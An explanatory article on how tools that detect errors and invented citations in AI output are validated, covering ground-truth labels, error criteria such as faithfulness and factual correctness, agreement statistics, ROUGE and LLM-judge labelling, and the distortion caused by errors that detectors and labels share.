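# Ground truth for validating tools that detect AI errors, and the role of human-authored benchmarks

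## How an error detector is tested

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text from patterns learned from a very large body of writing. LLMs produce fluent summaries, answers and computer code, but some of this output is false. A summary may give the wrong date for an event or credit a finding to the wrong researcher. It may also contain a fabrication, which is invented material presented as real, such as a reference to a paper that nobody wrote. Researchers often call all of these errors hallucinations.

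People cannot check all AI output by hand, so researchers and companies have built tools that look for errors automatically. Here, an instrument is any tool that gives a verdict on AI output. Citation checkers, which are among the simplest, look up each reference in databases of publications. Other detectors use no outside source. Some draw several answers to the same question from a model and measure how much they differ, while others examine the model's internal representations. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade or label another model's output.

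An error detector can flag sound output or pass faulty output, and a single verdict does not show whether it has made either mistake. In 2026 the program chairs of ACL, a large computational linguistics conference, ran an automated system over the final versions of accepted papers. Human experts reviewed every citation the system flagged, and the chairs then rejected more than 100 papers for citing literature that does not exist. (A later decision sent the affected papers through the normal resubmission process.) The human review protected authors against false alarms, but it could not catch invented citations that the system had passed, because reviewers saw only the flagged ones. The number of rejected papers therefore does not show how many others contained invented citations.

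Testing an error detector requires AI outputs that are already labeled for errors. The tester runs the detector on these outputs and compares its verdicts with the labels, which the test treats as correct. The labels are called the ground truth, and the outputs and labels together are called a validation set.

### The four parts of a validation set

Suppose a research institute wants to test a detector of invented citations on 1,000 AI-written summaries of scientific work, 100 of which contain an invented citation. (These figures, and the detector's results below, are illustrative.) The task is what someone asked the model to do, such as summarise the research on school meals and attendance, with references. The response is the summary the model wrote. The label records whether that summary contains an error, and the criterion is the rule for deciding what counts as one.

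The criterion for what counts as an error is the easiest part of a test to overlook. A summary might cite a real paper but give the wrong year. That is an error if the rule counts any false bibliographic detail, but not if it counts only citations to works that do not exist. A detector that flags the summary is therefore correct under the first rule and raises a false alarm under the second. Rules for factual claims can also differ on whether to count a true statement as an error when the given source does not mention it.

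The questions, answers and labels in a benchmark can come from different sources. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, describe the usual way to test detectors on question answering. The testers take questions and reference answers (answers supplied as correct) from an existing dataset. An LLM then writes new answers to the questions, and an automated procedure labels each one by comparing it with the reference. If people wrote the original questions, somebody might reasonably call the result a human benchmark, even though no person has looked at any of the answers that the detector has to judge.

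The reverse can also occur, where a model writes the tasks and people read and label the responses. That set could also be called a "human benchmark". Even when people supply every label, the text they judge may be written by people or by models. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) assembled 20 datasets with human labels, some covering text written by people and others text generated by models. "Human benchmark" is therefore nearly useless as a description unless it is clear which part humans supplied. A human-authored task corpus, for instance, is a set of test tasks that people wrote, regardless of who did the labelling.

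### Reading the results

Suppose the detector in the example flags 90 of the 100 faulty summaries and 45 of the 900 clean ones. Each summary then falls into one of four cells.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an invented citation | 90 hits | 10 misses | 100 |
| Clean | 45 false alarms | 855 correct passes | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of clean outputs that it leaves unflagged, here 855 out of 900, or 0.95. An editor at the institute sees only the 135 flagged summaries, so she cares about precision, the share of flags that are right, which is 90 out of 135, or 67%. One flag in three is wrong because clean summaries far outnumber those with errors, and flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms.

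Raw agreement, the share of all verdicts that match the labels, can also be misleading when most summaries are clean. The detector matches the labels on 945 of 1,000 summaries, or 94.5%. A detector that never flags anything would find none of the invented citations but still score 90%, because 900 of the summaries are clean.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement that two sets of labels would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label, and asks how much of the remaining room for agreement they fill. The formula, as *Measuring agreement among several raters* gives it, is

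kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the ground truth labels 10% of summaries faulty and the detector labels 13.5% faulty. By chance, both would label a summary faulty 0.10 × 0.135 = 1.35% of the time and clean 0.90 × 0.865 = 77.85% of the time, so chance agreement is 79.2%. Observed agreement is 94.5%, so kappa is (0.945 − 0.792) / (1 − 0.792), or about 0.74. For the detector that never flags anything, chance agreement and observed agreement are both 90%, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and a negative kappa means the two sets of labels agree less often than expected by chance.

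These measures do not all travel equally well from the test to ordinary use. Keep the detector's sensitivity at 0.90 and its specificity at 0.95, and vary only how common invented citations are:

| Share of summaries with an invented citation | Precision | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 92.5% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 67% | 94.5% | 0.74 |
| 1% | 15% | 95.0% | 0.25 |

Raw agreement hardly moves, and it even rises slightly as the flags become nearly worthless. Medical statisticians know the effect well from screening for rare diseases. *How to Ease the Pain*, a guide for developers of diagnostic tests, gives the case of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, whose precision is 82% when half the people tested are ill and 19% when one in twenty is. Testers of AI detectors often gather errors on purpose, since a set with only a handful of them says little about sensitivity,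 and the precision they report then belongs to that mixture. Someone who knows roughly how common errors are in real use (call the share *p*) can work out the precision to expect there:

precision = sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

This works only if sensitivity and specificity stay constant, which, according to the same guide, requires the same reference standard and similar settings and populations. A detector may well meet neither condition. If next year's models generate more plausible fake references, its sensitivity can fall even though its code hasn't changed.

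A detector's specificity also depends on the unit being judged. Suppose the 0.95 had described single citations instead of whole summaries, and a typical summary has ten citations. If false alarms are independent, a summary with no errors would avoid being flagged only 0.95^10 of the time, or about 60%, so the same detector would have a specificity of 0.95 per citation and about 0.60 per summary.

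Many detectors give a score instead of a yes or no. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that compares 16 detection methods, evaluates these scores mainly by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random faulty output gets a higher score than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC covers every possible cut-off between "flag" and "pass", it does not show how many false alarms a user will get at the cut-off they choose.

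### Five citation checkers on one small test

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran a test similar to the invented example. They took 104 references from three scholarly documents, verified each by hand, and found 33 problematic. They then ran five existing citation checkers on the same references. Their paper reports the four counts for each tool, and the other columns are calculated from these counts.

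| Tool | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct passes | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 36 | 35 | 97% | 49% | 47% | 0.36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 34 | 37 | 94% | 52% | 48% | 0.37 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 28 | 43 | 88% | 61% | 51% | 0.41 |
| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 53 | 18 | 73% | 25% | 31% | −0.01 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 20 | 51 | 55% | 72% | 47% | 0.25 |

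A tool that flagged nothing would have agreed with the labels on 71 of the 104 references, or 68%. Only Hallucinator did better, agreeing on 72. HalRef agreed about as often as would be expected by chance. RefChecker can still be more useful than a tool that flags nothing, because it found all but one of the problem references. Someone who checks its 68 flags by hand can skip the other 36 references and miss only one problem. When errors are rarer, a smaller share of the flags is correct. If one reference in a hundred were problematic, RefChecker's precision would be about 2%, using its sensitivity and specificity in the formula above.

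These percentages rest on a small sample. It contains only 33 problematic references, so each one changes sensitivity by about three percentage points, and 26 of them come from one document. The criterion also covers more than invented citations. "Problematic" includes references with wrong titles, mismatched authors or incorrect DOIs (the permanent identifiers of publications), as well as references that nobody could verify. RefChecker's 97% is therefore not its sensitivity to invented citations, which can't be calculated from the published counts. False alarms can also result from faulty extraction of references from PDFs or gaps in the databases, which Badalova and Mayr list among the tools' common limitations. HalluCiteChecker, for example, searches local copies of three databases and may flag a real article that is missing from them.

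### Where the labels come from

In that test people produced the labels, by looking up each reference. They are one of five label sources.

A tester can also establish ground truth by running something and observing the result. To check a model's claim that a piece of code sorts lists correctly, for example, the tester can run the code on some lists. When the relevant facts are already recorded, the tester can consult the records. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, a 2026 audit of invented references, mentions a study that checked 3,451 model-written citations against Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. The tester can also make the faulty items herself, so that she knows from the start which they are. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), which presents a citation checker, created a test set of 2,450 synthetic citations this way.

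The fifth source of labels is models. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of detectors that learn to recognise factual errors, used labels from an LLM judge. It acknowledges that its scores measure agreement with those labels. Whether they also measure success at finding errors depends on how accurate the judge was, and for some of the material the judge could rely only on its stored knowledge.

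Which of these five sources can serve as ground truth depends on the claim being made about the detector. In the example, "the detector catches 90% of invented citations" could be based on 100 citations that a program inserted into finished summaries, or on 100 that a model invented in ordinary use without being asked to. The percentage is calculated the same way in both cases, but only the second set directly tests the detector on the kind of error the institute will meet in practice.

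Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the term while designing tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language model benchmarks, where it means how strongly a score supports a claim about the phenomenon of interest. Suppose that all 100 invented citations in the validation set name "John Doe" as their author. A program that searches for "John Doe" would then have a sensitivity of 1.0. The labels and the calculation would be correct, but the score would be evidence of little more than the program's ability to find that placeholder name.

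Every figure so far rests on the assumption that the labels are correct. That assumption is least safe when a model supplies the labels and the detector runs on the same model or a closely related one. The labels and the detector's verdicts may agree because both are right or because both contain the same mistake, and kappa alone cannot distinguish these cases.

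## Which kind of error the label records

An accurate label can still mislead a tester who misunderstands what it records. Test sets for error detectors often give each output a single yes-or-no label called "hallucination", but the term covers at least three different properties. An output lacks faithfulness if it makes a claim that the given source or reference answer does not support. It lacks factual correctness if it makes a false claim, whether or not the source mentions it. It contains a fabrication if it reports something made up, such as a nonexistent paper or a check that nobody ran.

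The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines hallucination as text that is either nonfactual or unfaithful, and classifies fabrication as nonfactual. That definition may be good enough for organizing the literature, but someone who finds "hallucination: yes" in a dataset cannot tell whether the output was false. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several overlapping schemes and concludes that the field is still working out its categories.

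Treating every unsupported statement as false used to cause fewer mistakes. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) studied one-sentence summaries and separated two ways of being unfaithful: distorting what the document contains (intrinsic hallucination) and adding something that does not follow from it (extrinsic hallucination). Extrinsic hallucinations can be true, but over 90% of those found in the study were erroneous. That figure applies to the models of the time and to a setting where the source was a whole document. In question answering, the reference is often a single name or date, which leaves almost anything else in the answer unsupported.

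### Hard cases

Suppose the institute's model summarises a report on school meals (an invented example, like the rest of the institute's work) and adds the year the national meals programme began. The year is right but isn't in the report, so the summary is correct but unfaithful. If the summary instead repeats a wrong attendance figure from the report, it is faithful but incorrect.

Citations are harder to label because a true sentence can carry a false citation. Suppose the summary correctly states that free meals raise attendance, but cites a real paper that deals only with pupils' weight. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, argues that a citation establishes both that the earlier work exists and that it supports what the citing author claims. On that view the citation is itself a claim, and here it is false even though the sentence is true. A labeller who reads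 only the sentence will mark it error-free, and a database lookup will also miss the error because the paper exists. Incomplete support is common. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) reports that on ALCE, an earlier benchmark of citation quality, even the best systems gave complete supporting citations for only about half of their answers.

A true claim can also come with an invented source. In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), an English High Court case, the claimant's lawyers argued that the council had failed to consider relevant evidence, and cited a precedent. Local Government Lawyer reported that the precedent did not exist, although the judge found the submission "wholly logical, reasonable and fair in law". A check of the legal argument alone would therefore have missed the error. The judge could not make a finding that AI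 was to blame, according to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025).

| Case | Faithful? | Factually correct? | Free of fabrication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True detail missing from the source | No | Yes | Yes |
| Error copied from the source | Yes | No | Yes |
| True claim, real paper that does not support it | Not to the cited paper | Only if the citation does not count as a claim | Yes |
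| True claim, invented paper | No cited source to be faithful to | Only if the citation does not count as a claim | No |

Even "invented" needs a definition. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, counts a citation as hallucinated if no scholarly source matches all its essential details, such as title, authors and year. A real paper credited to the wrong people therefore counts. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that Ansari sorted 100 fabricated citations from papers at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and found that 66 were total fabrications, 27 had partly corrupted details, and the rest fell into smaller groups. If the institute's 100 faulty summaries had the same mix, a rule that counts only total fabrications would leave 66 of them. The detector missed 10 of the 100, so its sensitivity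 under the narrower rule could be anywhere from 85%, if all 10 misses were among the 66, to 100%, if none were.

### Two formal criteria

Valjakka and colleagues write faithfulness and factual correctness as two rules for labelling an answer *a* against a reference *R*. They treat the answer as a set of claims, each called *c*, and a label of 1 means "hallucination":

y_faith(*a*, *R*) = 1 if, for at least one claim *c* in *a*, *R* does not support *c*

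y_fact(*a*, *R*) = 1 if, for at least one claim *c* in *a*, *R* contradicts *c*, or *c* is specific enough to verify and is false

The rules come apart over claims on which the reference is silent. Under the first rule silence is enough for an error label. Under the second, somebody has to find out whether the claim is true. Take the question "What is the capital of France?" with the reference answer "Paris":

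| Answer | Faithfulness rule | Correctness rule |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | Clean | Clean |
| Paris, which lies on the Seine | Error | Clean |
| Paris, founded in 1887 | Error | Error |
| Lyon | Error | Error |
| I am not sure | Clean | Clean |

Error labels under the correctness rule depend on the reference as well as on the facts. Contradicting the reference is enough to earn an error label, so a correct answer gets one if it contradicts an outdated reference. Vague false claims that don't contradict the reference are not labelled as errors, because the rule otherwise covers only specific details such as names, dates and numbers. Neither rule mentions fabrication, so the correctness rule covers an invented paper only if the labeller treats "this paper exists" as one of the claims.

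Other researchers define the same terms differently. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, uses "faithfulness hallucination" for an answer that misreads the question. Its annotators label an otherwise sound answer with a partly inaccurate detail "no hallucination" and record the faulty passage separately. They would therefore give that label to "Paris, founded in 1887", which Valjakka and colleagues would count as an error. Neither group counts "I am not sure" as an error, but Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, count refusals to answer as hallucinations.

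### How far the criterion changes the labels

To find out how much the choice matters, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three public datasets: trivia, questions that require combining several facts, and questions that invite common misconceptions. Three open-weight models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) answered every question, giving 900 answers. One annotator labelled each answer for factual correctness, starting from the reference and looking things up when the reference was not enough. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers, and agreement between the two was 0.808, measured by kappa.

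Seven LLM judges labelled the same 900 answers under different prompts. Under the faithfulness prompt, judges had to flag any claim the reference did not support and use no outside knowledge. Under the correctness prompt, they were not to count a correct detail as a hallucination just because it was missing from the reference. These are the results for the two most capable judges, measured against the main annotator:

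| Judge | Answers by | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | Kappa, correctness prompt | False alarms / misses, faithfulness | False alarms / misses, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Llama-3-8B | 0.306 | 0.779 | 110 / 1 | 20 / 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | Gemma-2-9B | 0.240 | 0.766 | 127 / 3 | 16 / 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mistral-7B | 0.021 | 0.619 | 144 / 0 | 40 / 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Llama-3-8B | 0.712 | 0.764 | 27 / 16 | 17 / 18 |
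| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemma-2-9B | 0.740 | 0.764 | 29 / 9 | 13 / 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistral-7B | 0.693 | 0.706 | 28 / 18 | 24 / 20 |

The kappa of 0.021 is close to chance. The annotator had found 153 of Mistral's 300 answers faulty and 147 clean. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged all 153 faulty answers and 144 of the 147 clean ones, so its labels were almost useless for identifying which answers were false.

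This does not show that GPT-5.4 judged badly. It was instructed to flag unsupported claims and may have done so accurately, but nobody labelled the answers for faithfulness. Claude Opus 4.7, given the same instructions, flagged only 28 of the 147 clean answers, and changing the prompt had little effect. It seems to have applied something close to the correctness rule under either prompt, so its labels were more useful here because it followed the instructions loosely. Valjakka and colleagues leave the cause open, but a tester who replaces one judge with another may change the criterion without changing the prompt.

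Because the correctness prompt was also longer and more structured than the faithfulness prompt, Valjakka and colleagues tested whether the extra guidance explained the difference in agreement. They wrote a short and a structured version of each prompt and gave all four to a smaller judge, GPT-5-mini. Over the 900 answers, the faithfulness prompts reached kappas of 0.409 (short) and 0.305 (structured), and the correctness prompts reached 0.714 (short) and 0.739 (structured). The criterion accounted for most of the difference, and more structure lowered agreement under the faithfulness rule.

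They also tested directly whether added material caused the false alarms. They took 140 answers that both annotators had called clean and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, delete everything except the core answer. People checked the results and discarded two bad cuts. Using the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini had flagged 73 of the remaining 138 answers (52.9%) before the cuts and flagged 32 (23.2%) after them. Added material therefore doesn't explain all the false alarms. The deleted text included true factual details, but also hedging and remarks about being an AI, which a one-word reference can't support either.

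A better-worded criterion did not help every judge. Llama-3-8B passed six simple test cases for the correctness rule, but when it labelled Mistral's answers with that rule in its prompt, its false alarms fell from 65 to 2, its misses rose from 43 to 117, and its kappa fell.

These numbers come from three small generators, English questions and short references, and rest mainly on one person's labels. Long answers are a particular concern when applying the numbers to research summaries. The length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers, and on those GPT-5.4's kappa under the correctness prompt was 0.56, compared with 0.79 on complete answers. The two humans also agreed less often on the truncated answers, but the drop was smaller (0.83 to 0.75). Even among complete answers, the judges disagreed with the annotator more as length increased. These limitations don't cast doubt on the contrast between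 the two prompts, which appeared for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini on both complete and truncated answers.

### Entailment and word overlap

Researchers also label answers without an LLM judge, for example by using an entailment model, a program trained to decide whether one text follows from another. The tester counts an answer as an error if the entailment model decides that it doesn't follow from the reference. This is almost purely the faithfulness rule, because an answer that adds that Paris lies on the Seine doesn't follow from a reference that is just "Paris". With a cut-off of 0.5, the entailment model that Valjakka and colleagues tried flagged 468 of the 499 answers their annotator had found clean.

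ROUGE is older and cruder. It is a family of word-overlap scores that Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for evaluating summaries. The version called ROUGE-L finds the longest run of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. In its usual form,

score = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

The tester picks a cut-off score and labels every answer below it a hallucination. Janiak and colleagues used 0.3, in line with earlier work. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) used 0.5, and *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) replaced ROUGE with AlignScore, a trained scoring model.

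Three examples from Janiak and colleagues show what the formula does. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied that it "was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813". The full answer has twelve words and the reference, "1813", has one, so the score is 2 × 1 / 13, or 0.15, and the answer is labeled an error. For a question about something a topographic map shows, "Elevation" scores 0 against the reference "Relief". But "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against "24 episodes" and passes, although the question asks for the number.

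With a one-word reference, the ROUGE score of an *n*-word answer cannot exceed 2 / (*n* + 1). A cut-off of 0.3 therefore labels every answer of six or more words a hallucination, whether or not it is correct, and a cut-off of 0.5 does the same to every answer of four or more words. When Valjakka and colleagues searched for the cut-offs that best matched their annotator, they found values between 0.03 and 0.07. Kappa was still below 0.5 at those values, and ROUGE now mostly missed errors instead of raising false alarms. ROUGE can also miss errors in summarisation. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that a summary full of hallucinated content can score high on ROUGE.

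### What the labels do to a detector's score

All this affects a detector's results when it is tested against the labels. Janiak and colleagues had Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answer questions from three datasets, ran several detectors on the answers, and computed each detector's AUROC twice, once with labels from ROUGE-L and once with labels from an LLM judge. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared the meaning of each answer with the reference. The table gives some of the results for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google.

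| Detector | AUROC, ROUGE labels | AUROC, LLM-judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length alone | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's words were under the model that wrote them, and a high value makes the answer suspect. Effective rank and Eigenscore rely on the model's internal representations, and semantic entropy relies on differences in meaning between sampled answers. Both columns cover the same answers and detectors and differ only in the labels. Changing the labels takes perplexity from apparently strong to not much better than chance. (Janiak and colleagues put the drop at 45.9%, which is relative to the lower score. Relative to the higher score, 0.852, it is 31%.) Semantic entropy moves from last place in the table to first.

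The first row suggests why. ROUGE penalises long answers, so a detector that only counts words can predict its labels very well, and this one beat all the other detectors. ROUGE labelled only 7.8% of Mistral's answers correct, while the judge labelled 39.0% correct. A detector that responds to length will score well under such labels even if it can't recognise false statements.

ROUGE's labels did not inflate every detector's score. On Llama's answers to trivia questions, perplexity scored higher with the judge's labels (0.789) than with ROUGE's (0.733). When the prompt included five examples of short answers, perplexity on Llama's answers averaged 0.783 under one set of labels and 0.784 under the other. That fits the length explanation, since ROUGE penalises answers less when they are in the same format as the reference. For Mistral, a large gap between the scores remained even with the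 examples.

The judge's labels are not the truth either. Janiak and colleagues had three people check 200 of Mistral's answers, and measured both label sources against them:

| Label source | Precision | Recall (sensitivity) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.401 | 0.957 |
| LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.957 |

ROUGE and the judge both caught nearly all the errors, but six in ten of ROUGE's error labels were wrong, compared with roughly one in four of the judge's. In one passage, Janiak and colleagues describe ROUGE as precise but prone to missing errors, which contradicts their own figures. They selected the 200 answers around conflicts between ROUGE and the judge to study how ROUGE fails. The sample is good evidence that ROUGE is often wrong when the two disagree, but it can't show how often either is wrong across all answers. The figure of 0.584 is therefore a second estimate of how well perplexity detects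 errors, probably a better one, though it also contains errors.

### What a validation report must state about its criterion

Faithfulness is sometimes exactly the right target. A clinic that wants a summary of a patient's notes does not want the model to add things, even true ones. What a report can't do is measure one property and announce the other, and readers can only check this if the report gives the rule in enough detail to apply it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that any definition has to settle what counts as true for the task, which part of it the model could see, and what happens when sources conflict. For a detector of invented citations, the institute might write:

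We label a summary faulty if it cites at least one work that does not exist. We check whether a work exists using publication records and, where these are incomplete, a manual search. We do not count it as an error if a citation to a real work gives the wrong year or misspells an author's name, or if the work does not support the sentence citing it.

From this rule, a reader can tell that a sensitivity of 0.90 does not measure how well the tool detects unsupported claims, and that the paper on pupils' weight would count as clean. The rule would still need to cover works whose existence nobody can confirm or rule out, and summaries that cite nothing.

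The report also has to state how the label source applied the rule, by giving the judge model's full prompt, name and version, or the ROUGE cut-off. If a program or a model did the labelling, people should have labelled a sample by the same written rule, and the report should give the agreement and count false alarms and misses separately. The rule has to be the same because agreement under one rule doesn't validate labels made under another. For example, two annotators who flag every unsupported claim may agree almost perfectly, but their kappa would not be evidence that the claims they flagged were false.

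## How shared errors distort a validation

Even with a clear criterion, some labels will be wrong. A wrong label lowers a detector's score when the detector's verdict is correct, and raises it when the detector makes the same mistake, because that mistake counts as a success.

A detector and its ground truth are independent if, given the true state of a case, an error by one does not make an error by the other more likely:

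P(detector wrong | label wrong, true state) = P(detector wrong | true state)

Independence has to be defined conditional on the true state, because any two good sources agree most of the time simply by both being right. Suppose the labels and the detector each wrongly mark 45 of the institute's 900 clean summaries (5%) as faulty. The detector will flag two or three of the 45 mislabelled summaries (about 5%) if the errors are independent, and all 45 if the errors are all shared.

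### Four ways to lose independence

Shared errors arise most directly if the institute has a model label the summaries and then builds its detector on the same model. The model may mistake a real but obscure paper for an invented one both times. A related model, from the same company or trained on much the same text, may have the same gap in its knowledge.

Human labelling does not remove shared errors if the labellers rely on the same flawed evidence as the detector. Suppose Crossref has no record of a real article in a small journal. The detector looks the article up, finds nothing and flags it as invented. A person who runs the same search also labels it invented, so the validation counts the detector's error as a correct detection. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, warns that testers often cannot assume the classifier and the reference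 are independent, especially when both rest on the same phenomenon or process.

Independence also fails when labellers see the detector's verdict. Someone who knows that a tool has flagged a citation may look harder for a fault in it, or stop searching for the cited paper sooner. Medical researchers have studied this problem in diagnostic tests. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) calls it diagnostic review bias and distinguishes it from incorporation bias, in which the test under study forms part of the reference standard. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) calls both incorporation bias, since in both cases the test result affects who is counted as ill.

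One example from Kohn and colleagues is a study of how well troponin T, a protein in the blood, predicts major cardiac events. The study counted heart attacks among those events and defined a heart attack by raised troponin T. A subtler example is a study of a blood test for heart failure. Two cardiologists made the reference diagnosis without seeing the blood test result, but they saw each patient's chest x-ray. The study reported that an enlarged heart on the x-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. Kohn and colleagues point out that this shows only that the cardiologists gave heart size a lot of weight. Because the cardiologists had used the x-ray, their diagnoses were a sound reference for the blood test but not for the x-ray, and a validation set can likewise be independent of one detector but not of another.

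Someone testing an AI error detector would make the troponin mistake if they labelled summaries by a majority vote of several tools and gave the detector one of the votes. Leaving out the test being evaluated can also cause labelling errors, if it carries information that the labellers need. The protocol of *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn’s disease)*, a trial of two kinds of bowel scan, says that its expert panel may overrate the scans if it sees them but may misdiagnose patients if it doesn't. Some researchers have proposed that a panel record an opinion without the test before seeing its result. The METRIC team judged that impractical on the scale of their trial, but it would take little work for a few hundred citations.

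The direction of the effect is clearer than its size in practice. *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy* (Rutjes, 2004) reviewed the empirical evidence and found little or none on incorporation bias.

### What a perfect detector scores

Suppose the labels on the institute's 1,000 summaries have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. They mark 90 of the 100 faulty summaries and 45 of the 900 clean ones as faulty, 135 in total. A perfect detector flags only the 100 faulty summaries. It therefore flags 90 of the 135 summaries labelled faulty, so its apparent sensitivity is 90 / 135, or 67%. The tester will report 45 clean summaries as missed errors and 10 faulty summaries as false alarms.

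For any detector with independent errors, the calculation needs only *w*, the share of error labels that are right (here 90 / 135). On those summaries the detector flags at its true sensitivity. On the rest, which are really clean, it flags at its false-alarm rate. So

apparent sensitivity = *w* × sensitivity + (1 − *w*) × (1 − specificity)

This is an average of the true sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. If a detector flags faulty summaries more often than clean ones, independent label errors therefore lower its measured sensitivity, or leave it unchanged if *w* is 1.

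Shared errors have the opposite effect. The table compares the perfect detector with one whose true sensitivity and specificity are 0.90 and 0.95, the same as the labels'. The correlation is between the detector's errors and the labels' errors, among both faulty and clean summaries.

| Detector | Correlation with label errors | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | None (it makes no errors) | 67% | 99% |
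| 0.90 / 0.95 | 0 | 62% | 94% |
| 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.4 | 77% | 96% |
| 0.90 / 0.95 | 1 (it copies the labels) | 100% | 100% |

A detector that copies the labels gets a perfect score and beats a detector that makes no errors. With a correlation of only 0.4 between its errors and the labels' errors, the flawed detector already has a higher measured sensitivity than the perfect one, though its measured 77% is still below its true 90%. Label errors lower its measured sensitivity, and shared errors raise it. At a correlation of about 0.74 the two effects cancel and the measured sensitivity equals the true 90%, so a believable score is not evidence that the labels are good.

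Most of the perfect detector's loss in apparent sensitivity comes from clean summaries mislabelled as faulty, because there are so many clean summaries to mislabel. If the labels had a specificity of 0.99 instead of 0.95, the detector's apparent sensitivity would be 90 / 99, or 91%. If no clean summaries were labelled faulty, it would be 100%, however many errors the labels missed. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a worked example of this kind, in which the reference test finds only half of the patients with typhoid but never misdiagnoses a healthy person. Measured against that reference, a second test with a true sensitivity of 80% has an apparent sensitivity of 80% if the two tests' errors are independent, but 96% if their results correlate at 0.4 among the ill.

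Shared errors can also make a useless detector look good. Foody simulated a classifier no better than a coin toss and tested it against a reference that was wrong on 30% of cases, all of which the classifier also got wrong. On 1,000 cases, half of them faulty, the classifier flags 250 of the 500 faulty cases and 250 of the 500 clean ones. But the reference labels 150 of the faulty cases the classifier missed as clean, and 150 of the clean cases it flagged as faulty. The classifier therefore flags 400 of the 500 cases labeled faulty and passes 400 of the 500 labeled clean, so its apparent sensitivity and specificity are both 80%.

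In simulations, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that an imperfect reference often did little harm to the estimated difference between two diagnostic tests, but caused strong bias when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's and the other's did not. The same situation arises when a tester uses LLM-made labels to compare an LLM judge with a database lookup. Statistical corrections for imperfect labels do not necessarily help. Every method that *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tried performed poorly once the errors were dependent.

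### How often models make the same mistakes

How much shared errors distort a validation depends on how common they are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models, the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%.

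Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

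Random choice is a low baseline, since anyone would find some wrong options more tempting than others. The measure also does not directly apply to error detectors. A yes-or-no verdict can be wrong in only one way, so two detectors that are both wrong about a summary always agree. The relevant measure for detectors is how often they are wrong about the same summaries.

The measure is directly relevant to scoring models against another model's answers. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company or architecture and scored all the other models using its answers as the key. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one supplying the key, especially those from the same company or architecture, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

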